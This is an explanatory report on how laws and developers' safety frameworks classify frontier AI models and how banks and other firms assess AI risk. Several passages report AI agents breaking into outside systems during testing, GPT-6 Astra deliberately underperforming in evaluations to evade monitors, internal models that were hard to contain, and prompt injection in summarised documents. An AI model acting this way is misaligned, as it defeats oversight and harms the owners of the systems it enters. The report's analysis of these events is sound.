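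These laws apply to developers anywhere in the world if people in the three states can use their models, so a company will probably build one compliance programme around the strictest rule on each point. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and said that the three states were beginning to create a national framework in practice. All three laws copied the same compute threshold, so they all miss models trained efficiently enough to fall below it, including most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

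### Federal policy

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, contained two definitions. The first was of a "dual-use foundation model", which is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Examples of these tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and evading human control through deception. The definition resembled the danger test that Anderljung's group had proposed three months earlier. As in the EU, a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

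Companies could not readily apply that definition to a model in training, so the order added a temporary second definition for reporting to the government. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The lower threshold reflected the idea that a specialised biological model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the training computation. The three state laws adopted the 10²⁶ figure but have no separate threshold for biological models.

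President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before Grok 3 became the first released model known to exceed the 10²⁶ threshold. The threshold remains in American law only because states copied it into their own laws.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, relies on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to identify a "covered frontier model" and gives no compute figure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, as Mondaq notes. Developers of these models are supposed to give the government access up to 30 days before release, under a framework that the order calls voluntary.

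A capability test like this can catch an efficient model that the state laws miss. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents companies from working out in advance whether their models are covered, and outsiders from checking whether the government treats competitors alike. A test of hacking ability also will not identify a model whose main danger is in biology.

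The government has not published the framework either. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

Events in June had already cast doubt on how voluntary the arrangement was. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result works like a licensing system, although the order explicitly disclaims one. For a developer deciding when to launch a model, the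 government's willingness to use export controls may matter more than any published definition.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, would put a federal definition into law, but in July Mondaq considered federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term. A federal law could override state laws, and SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

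### The same three models under each law

Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million offers three general language models in the EU and all three states. The first took as much compute to train as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the second took as much as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the third took about half as much as Grok 3. The table assumes all the laws are in force.

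| Law | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model; upper tier only if its capabilities or impact justify it | Presumed to have systemic risk | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, with the duties of a large developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, with the duties of a large developer |
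| Illinois SB 315 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, with the duties of a large developer and yearly audits |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Below the reporting threshold | Below the reporting threshold | Above the reporting threshold |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on the classified benchmark | Depends on the classified benchmark | Depends on the classified benchmark |

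The laws differ most in how they treat the middle model. The EU requires the developer to test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, while the three states don't classify it as a frontier model. Anthropic's proposal to lower the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers would remove this difference.

Compute may be a poor guide to ability. The smallest model in the table could be the best in the world because its developer found much better algorithms, while the largest could be a disappointing experiment. In the EU, the developer of the largest could then try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission could designate the smallest. Under the state laws, the largest would remain a frontier model and the smallest would remain outside the law until the legislatures changed their definitions.

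### Should the law regulate companies instead?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes avoiding the problem of classifying models by applying frontier rules to large developers as companies. The rules could cover any company that spends above a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year, regardless of which models it produces.

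They argue that a company changes more slowly than its models. A developer may release a dozen models in a year, adapt each several times and find ways to train the next with far less compute. A regulator that regulates the company does not need a new classification each time. Small firms and university researchers would know they were exempt, even if cheaper chips let them train a model that would once have been considered enormous.

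They also argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves, and the events of 2026 support this. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during training and testing, when the company had no finished product to classify. How OpenAI contained and monitored its experiments, and its delay in telling the Australian government, mattered more than the exact amount of compute behind each model. Secrets about algorithms, which could help a thief build a competing model, are also not part of any one model.

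The case is weaker for dangerous models that come from small companies. Suppose a start-up spends $40 million in a year and uses distillation and openly published methods to build a model that is excellent at hacking. A $1 billion spending test would not cover it. Neither would the state laws if its training took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the EU could designate it. This is a practical concern because some open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, although regulators may find almost any rule hard to apply to a developer in another country.

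A spending test also needs a definition of which spending counts. A carmaker or an advertising company might spend over $1 billion on AI without training any general model. If the law exempts such companies based on the kind of model they build, it still has to classify models, though only roughly.

SB 53 already combines the two approaches, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have both a frontier model and revenue above $500 million. But a company without a frontier model is not a frontier developer under the law, whatever its revenue. For example, a laboratory with several billion dollars of revenue that trained each of its models with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not qualify, even if those models led every benchmark. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover it.

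Revenue is also a less suitable measure than spending. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but almost no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models. Under SB 53 it would be an ordinary frontier developer, with no duty to publish a safety framework.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger therefore suits duties that concern the whole company, such as security, internal use of models, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It is less suited to deciding which models need dangerous-capability tests, because a large developer also makes many small, harmless models. For that decision, a regulator still needs a criterion based on the model itself, and a power like the Commission's to designate the occasional model from a small company that also needs testing.

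## How do developers decide which models need stronger safeguards?

Leading developers test each new model for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a level the company set in advance, called a capability threshold, the company adds safeguards before releasing the model and sometimes before training it further. In 2026 this process delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, and companies disagree about which abilities need one.

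### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a fairly typical procedure:

1. Staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm and identify the smallest set of abilities it would need.
2. They test for those abilities. Testers give the model tools and extra inference compute where appropriate, because people who misuse it may do the same.
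3. They set an alert threshold below the dangerous level, to allow for progress before the next full test.
4. If a model reaches the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the dangerous level and plan a response.

The response usually includes security measures to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. Deployment measures limit what users can do. For example, the developer can check users' identities, screen conversations with separate programs called classifiers, or train the model to refuse some requests. The developer can also restrict its own work by isolating the model or pausing its training.

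The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to assess risks before release and, where appropriate, during training, and to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

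Some companies' published policies are weaker than the last of those promises. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared the policies of twelve developers and found conditions for halting development in only eight. The policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none. Anthropic's policy was one of the eight, but the company has since rewritten it.

### The thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

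Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has four thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of these weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few leading experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19.

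The third threshold covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive systems. Anthropic thinks this risk will appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

The fourth is automated research. Anthropic would consider it met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI seemed to be doubling the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year, so double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

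For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ a lot. At the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones and apply them to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to make theft or misuse unlikely, even by well-funded groups, but does not promise to achieve this alone.

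OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, defines two capability levels. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create entirely new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release. The safeguards required at the same level can differ by domain. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, a High rating for biology requires both security controls and protection against misuse, while a High rating for AI self-improvement requires only security controls.

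Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Before it releases a model that has reached one, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. The framework leaves the final decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, calls the framework's governance section thin.

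| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Risk domains | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
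| Levels | Two for weapons, one for each other domain | High and Critical | Critical levels, with lower tracked levels in some domains |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed internal body |
| What crossing a level requires | The safeguards Anthropic has planned, and an account of the remaining risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels |
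| Outside review | Required for some heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | Outside experts advise | Where Google DeepMind considers it appropriate |

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the division of roles at OpenAI.

The companies' lists of domains differ, so they could treat the same model differently. An exceptionally persuasive model could cross a threshold at Google DeepMind, but OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. A model that is exceptionally good at hacking could cross a threshold at either company, but Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking, a gap that mattered in April 2026.

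### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, but in testing the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. When Anthropic tested whether the model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

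Anthropic gave about fifty organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. This allowed companies and maintainers of widely used software to find and fix flaws in their own software. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers could have looked for the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

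Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to hold back the model. In the most prominent case of a developer holding back a model, the company therefore used its own judgement outside its thresholds. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because it acted on a danger that its rules did not cover. But the policy would not have stopped a less cautious management from releasing the model.

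Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with cybersecurity safeguards, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected customers. These releases suggest that the main obstacle to public release in April was a lack of safeguards good enough for general use. Holding a model back also gives defenders only a temporary head start, which would have lasted until some time between August and November, based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking.

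### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

GPT-6 Astra crossed a formal threshold. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

The decision took less than a month:

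- **7 August:** After several days of striking test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had held back until new security requirements were in place.
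- **1 September:** OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. In a protected operating system, the model had turned an ordinary user's access into full control.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released Astra with extra monitoring. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

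Some of the delay came instead from a two-week pause that OpenAI had already placed on certain training after its agent attacked Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models requires safeguards during development, but the company can only discover a dangerous ability after the model has acquired it. Some work on Astra was already running without the stricter protections when the test results came in. A developer can reduce this problem by securing all its large training runs in advance.

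OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as Critical. AISI considers both models' results on its cyber range to support the rating.

### One label, different safeguards

OpenAI applied different safeguards to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra because their cybersecurity ratings differed, although the models came out eight weeks apart and both were frontier models at launch by any definition based on rank. Sol was rated High, so OpenAI's framework mainly required protection around its release. Astra's Critical rating led OpenAI to encrypt copies of the model, tighten monitoring inside the company and require the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

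A model can also need strong safeguards without being at the frontier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family High in both cybersecurity and biology, including Luna, which few people would call a frontier model. Although the ratings were identical, OpenAI adapted the safeguards to what each model could do.

In biology, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card appeared in September, as having reached the lower weapons threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. Based on the findings about each model, Opus 5.5 mainly needs filters on dangerous chemistry and biology, while GPT-6 Astra needs controls on what it does on a network, so a developer looking only at the word "frontier" might wrongly give them the same protections.

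These ratings cannot be used to rank models across developers. Anthropic has no level like OpenAI's "Critical" for hacking, so the lack of such a rating for Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2 is not evidence of how well either model can hack.

### Can a company hold itself to its own rules?

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the February 2026 rewrite removed that pledge. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

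Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones may set the pace, and the careful developer may lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that has crossed the research threshold and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But a clear lead is rare in a race as close as the one between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

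In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and ambitious goals work better. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action that the company can change at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust its judgement.

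There is some evidence for Karnofsky's view. Anthropic publicly set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. But the goal did not require Anthropic to give up a release or a lead over competitors, the situations in which a binding promise would matter most.

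Another problem arises when developers base their safeguards partly on what competitors do. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI has said that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Each allowance is reasonable by itself, since one more model may add little risk. But if every company makes such allowances, they can all use the weakest safeguards on the market to justify weakening their own.

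Anthropic tries to limit this by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, to approve any decision in which such a comparison plays a major role. Anthropic must also admit when the overall risk is high, even if its own share is small. California's law holds large frontier developers to their published frameworks, though they still write the frameworks themselves.

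### What if the tests miss a sudden gain?

A threshold works only if the tests detect the ability in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to solve this with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. A year later it dropped the fixed margin because it had found that it could not confidently predict one with its methods.

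Weak testing can also miss an ability. The same review found that some of Anthropic's evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, both of which an attacker would use. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, but it began tracking such gaps.

Models may also come to hide their abilities. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This shows that Astra can hide an ability when told to, not that it would do so without instruction, but it still makes a low test score weaker evidence of safety. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

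Developers usually take precautions before the evidence is conclusive. In August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but it found this increasingly hard to establish and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. This caution helps when a model comes close to a threshold in testing, but not much when the tests show no sign of the ability. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.2 and biology, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

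### Stronger models inside the companies

A company can obey every release rule and still have a more dangerous model on its own computers. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the report, many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

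A model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into outside systems during evaluations. Thieves can also steal the weights of an unreleased model, and employees can misuse the model. A company can use a secret model to build stronger ones while outsiders know only about the versions on sale.

All three frameworks cover internal use, but to different extents. OpenAI's Critical level covers development, so it applied to Astra before release. Google DeepMind applies its misuse safeguards only to external release, but it also reviews high-risk internal uses when a model reaches its thresholds for AI research or misalignment. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. This deadline does not apply to a model whose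 only new danger is hacking or weapons.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. These steps address internal risk directly, but they are small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

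Outside evaluators can check what a company says about models that the public cannot use. In November, METR examined internal data from Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

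Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, but under its own plan the company must pursue ambitious security projects, record all critical development work and use AI to search those records for signs of sabotage or other threats. It must also let at least one outside reviewer see almost all of a Risk Report if the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the company's choice of reviewer.

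That access matters because it let METR find a problem in a report that Anthropic's own staff had written and approved. But METR could estimate the speed-up only because Anthropic let it see the data, and Anthropic's redactions prevent other researchers from fully checking that estimate. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, most outside checks of unreleased models depend on the developer's permission.

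## What does the distinction change for organisations that use AI?

AI models can harm an organisation whether it uses them itself or other people use them against it. Frontier models matter a great deal for attacks because they show what attackers will soon be able to do, and an organisation is exposed to those attacks even if it uses no AI. When an organisation assesses its own tools, what a model can access and which decisions it influences usually matter more than whether it is a frontier model, so an old, small model may need stricter controls than a frontier one.

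Suppose a mortgage broker bans its staff from using AI. The ban stops them pasting client files into a chatbot, but criminals can still use a model to find a security flaw in the broker's website or its payroll supplier's software. The ban also stops the broker using a model to find the flaw first. A bank with excellent network security can still turn away thousands of good customers because its lending model is bad. Financial supervisors published material on both kinds of harm in 2026, which makes finance a useful case study.

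### Attacks by people using frontier models

In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, said in a joint statement that current frontier models could already do more in cybersecurity than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. AISI's later tests on simulated networks support this claim, at least where no human defender responds.

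Most of the advice in the statement is ordinary security practice. Firms should deal with systems that suppliers no longer support, limit what each user can access, keep track of outside software (including open-source code) and be able to recover quickly. The authorities expect firms that have neglected these basics to become steadily more exposed. The main change is that firms will have to sort and fix many more flaws in less time, using automation where it is safe. The statement adds no new requirements, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) sees it as a signal of how the FCA will apply its existing rules.

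EU authorities went further in July, when the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, issued a warning. The board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The warning particularly concerns major payment and settlement systems, the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports. Many banks depend on the same few systems, so one successful attack could stop payments at banks that the attacker did not attack directly. The board expects frontier models to strengthen defences eventually but to favour attackers in the short term, according to Investment Executive's *Frontier AI is a threat to financial sector*.

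On the same day, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, wrote to their chief executives and told them to take "immediate and proactive measures". The banks had until 31 October to submit action plans, according to the Austrian supervisor FMA's *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. A&O Shearman's *ECB calls significant institutions to draft an action plan* (2026) explains that the letter holds banks' management bodies primarily responsible and describes a long-term change that does not depend on any one tool. Planning on that basis is sensible because a bank that prepared only for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would have been relying on Anthropic to keep one model restricted, while open-weight models were only a few months behind.

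The authorities do not share a definition of "frontier". The British statement leaves the term undefined, and Baker McKenzie supplies the usual comparative definition, the most advanced general-purpose systems. The ESRB instead means advanced models "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". This definition covers only the danger from hacking, so an open-weight model six months behind the leaders can meet it, while a model that leads in biology but cannot hack does not. The ESRB's definition is more useful to a security team because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the attacker used the most advanced model.

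### Using frontier models for defence

Firms can use the same models to search their own systems for flaws. On 2 September 2026 the FCA published a review of what firms had told it about this work, and the Bank of England published a companion article on harnesses. The Bank writes in *Frontier AI* (2026) that the benefits may depend as much on the harness as on the model. Firms told the FCA that the harness mattered more, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The firms were reporting impressions, not controlled comparisons, but their view is consistent with the large effect that harnesses had on ARC-AGI-3 scores.

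A harness also determines how much damage a model can do. A model finds more real flaws if it can see the firm's source code, its list of machines and the design of its defences, but that material would also be very useful to an intruder who took over the harness. The Bank of England reports that firms are therefore considering which code and business areas the model should not access, and are testing models in isolated copies of their systems. Firms generally regard connecting a model directly to a live network as riskier, particularly when the supplier has removed the model's cybersecurity safeguards so that it can do the work.

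Two banks might license the same model but deploy it differently. One gives it a read-only copy of the code for a single web application, in an isolated environment, and an engineer reviews each finding. The other gives it a login for the live network and lets it install its own repairs. The second bank may fix flaws sooner, but a bad repair could halt payments, and anyone who hijacked the harness would get the login. Someone with the authority to accept that risk should choose between these designs, not just the engineers who build them. The FCA asks firms who is responsible for decisions about using frontier AI for cyber resilience, and whether people with cyber, technology and business experience assess the results.

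A firm can also use the harness to avoid depending on one supplier. The Bank of England describes a layer of software that sends each job to a suitable model or tool, so that one can look for flaws and another can check the findings. The firm can then replace either without rebuilding everything. This layer takes more engineering and maintenance than a supplier's ready-made harness. The checking may also be less independent than it looks, because strong models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

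Finding flaws is useful only if the organisation can fix them. Suppose a model reports 1,000 possible flaws to a bank and experts dismiss 700. If the bank can safely repair 40 a month, the other 300 will take seven and a half months. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months, so attackers could have a comparable model while 20 to 140 of those flaws were still open. The order of repairs therefore matters, and the usual severity ratings are not enough to decide it. According to the Mondaq summary, frontier models can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so firms are also looking at how easily someone could exploit each flaw and which services it would affect.

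The September publications deal only with cyber defence and set no rules. The most detailed supervisory material on banks' use of AI in lending, payments and customer service is American.

### The American framework for "Super Intelligence"

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its bulletin of 4 November 2026, *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in everyday business. The name is misleading because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for everything that federal agencies used to call artificial intelligence, including a bank's simple customer-service chatbot. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the wording follows an executive order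 from September.

The OCC's framework ties controls to the possible consequences of using a system. According to a passage quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), risk ratings may depend on the potential harm, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it, "rather than the technical sophistication of the SI used". In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

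The OCC illustrates this with four tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with some or full autonomy; large effects that are hard to reverse | Autonomous payments; real-time credit decisions; releasing fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in decisions while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting; agents that contact customers; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
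| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve; reversible effects | Summarising internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
| 4: Low | Handles no customer or financial data and takes no direct action | Internal productivity tools; general coding help; answering employees' questions |

No tier mentions a model's size, training compute or benchmark scores. Coding help appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4 because the risk depends on what the assistant can change. The tiers are only examples, and the OCC does not require a particular scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each one, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

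Human review lowers a system's risk only if the reviewer can stop a mistake. The OCC distinguishes a person who approves each action before it happens from one who monitors the system and can step in. It also warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click", according to Crowell & Moring. Approving every action becomes impractical as volume grows. If a bank's agent made 10,000 payments a day and each took two minutes to check, the bank would need about 42 people working eight-hour days. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be ...", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. A bank can instead cap the size of payments the agent makes alone and have people check unusual ones.

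The framework also covers outside agents that are not hostile. Some bank customers want AI agents to make payments for them. If a customer disputes a payment, the bank has to work out whether the customer authorised it, and Crowell & Moring point out that giving an agent access does not settle this. A bank can face this problem even if it has no AI agents of its own.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Arnold & Porter's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Bank Use Of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It is meant mainly for generative AI and agents. Conventional statistical models, such as most credit scores, remain under guidance that the OCC and two other federal regulators issued in April 2026. Under that guidance, how rigorously a model is tested should depend on both its complexity and its importance,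 according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. Supervisors therefore still consider a model's technical sophistication, partly because complex models are harder to test, but this does not determine how much harm a mistake could do.

### Four questions to ask about any model

An organisation in any industry can apply the same reasoning by asking four questions about each use of AI:

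1. **Which model and version is it?** A product name is not enough, because one product can run several models. The organisation should record the version, the settings and who runs the model.
2. **What can it access, and what can it do unaided?** The list should include files, databases, email, payment systems and the internet. The FCA's Mills Review offers a scale for autonomy, from AI that helps on demand to AI that acts while a person observes, as Mondaq's *The Mills Review* describes.
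3. **What happens if it fails or someone misuses it?** The answer should cover who would be harmed, how many people it could affect before anyone noticed, and whether the organisation could undo the damage. Arnold & Porter note the OCC's point that an agent can stay available while doing the wrong thing, so an alarm that detects only outages would miss the problem.
4. **What changes if the supplier replaces or withdraws it?** Suppliers can change the model inside a product that a bank already uses, so a single test before launch may not be enough, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains. Withdrawal is a real possibility too, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

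A model's position relative to the frontier helps answer the first question and parts of the others. It suggests how capable the model is, how soon the supplier might replace it and whether a government might restrict it. It doesn't show what the organisation has connected to the model.

### An old loan screener and a frontier summariser

Suppose a bank runs a 7-billion-parameter open-weight language model from 2023 on its own computers. The model reads loan applications, rejects the weakest without human approval and passes the rest to loan officers. It is far behind the frontier, has no internet access and cannot carry out cyberattacks, but it sees applicants' financial details and can deny them loans.

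If 40,000 creditworthy people apply in a year and the model wrongly rejects 3 per cent of them, 1,200 people lose the chance of a loan. The bank may never notice these errors, because it sees when a borrower stops paying but does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The errors may also fall more heavily on some groups than others, as they did when models of this size ranked CVs. American lenders have to give rejected applicants reasons, so the bank must be able to trace each decision. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the OCC's method includes checking whether an AI output can be explained well enough to provide those reasons.

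This use is closest to the OCC's Tier 1 example of real-time credit decisions. If the model only advised loan officers who read every application, it would be closer to Tier 2. Replacing it with a frontier model might reduce the errors, but software would still be rejecting people, so the bank would need the same kinds of control: tests for bias, human review of a sample of rejected applications, and a way for applicants to appeal.

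The supplier cannot withdraw or change the old model, because the bank has its own copy. The bank's applicants will change, however. If many people in the area move from permanent jobs to freelance work, a screener that treats irregular income as a bad sign may start rejecting more good customers. The bank therefore has to keep testing the model, even though nobody has altered it.

The same bank also uses a leading frontier model to summarise public court rulings and company reports. The model receives a document and returns text, with no tools and no access to customer data, and an analyst checks important points against the original. The model may invent a fact, or someone may hide instructions in a document to distort the summary, but either error has to get past the analyst before it does harm. This use is close to Tier 4. If loan officers began to rely on the summaries in their credit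 memos, it would move towards Tier 3, where a person has to review them.

### When the summariser gets access to internal systems

Now suppose the bank connects the summariser to its shared files, customer database and email, and lets it update records and write to clients. The model and version are the same, so its classification under a benchmark or legal definition would not change, but almost everything else in the assessment would.

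| | Old loan screener | Summariser, public documents only | Summariser with internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small open-weight model from 2023 | Current frontier model | The same frontier model |
| Access | Applicants' financial details | Public documents | Client files, records and email |
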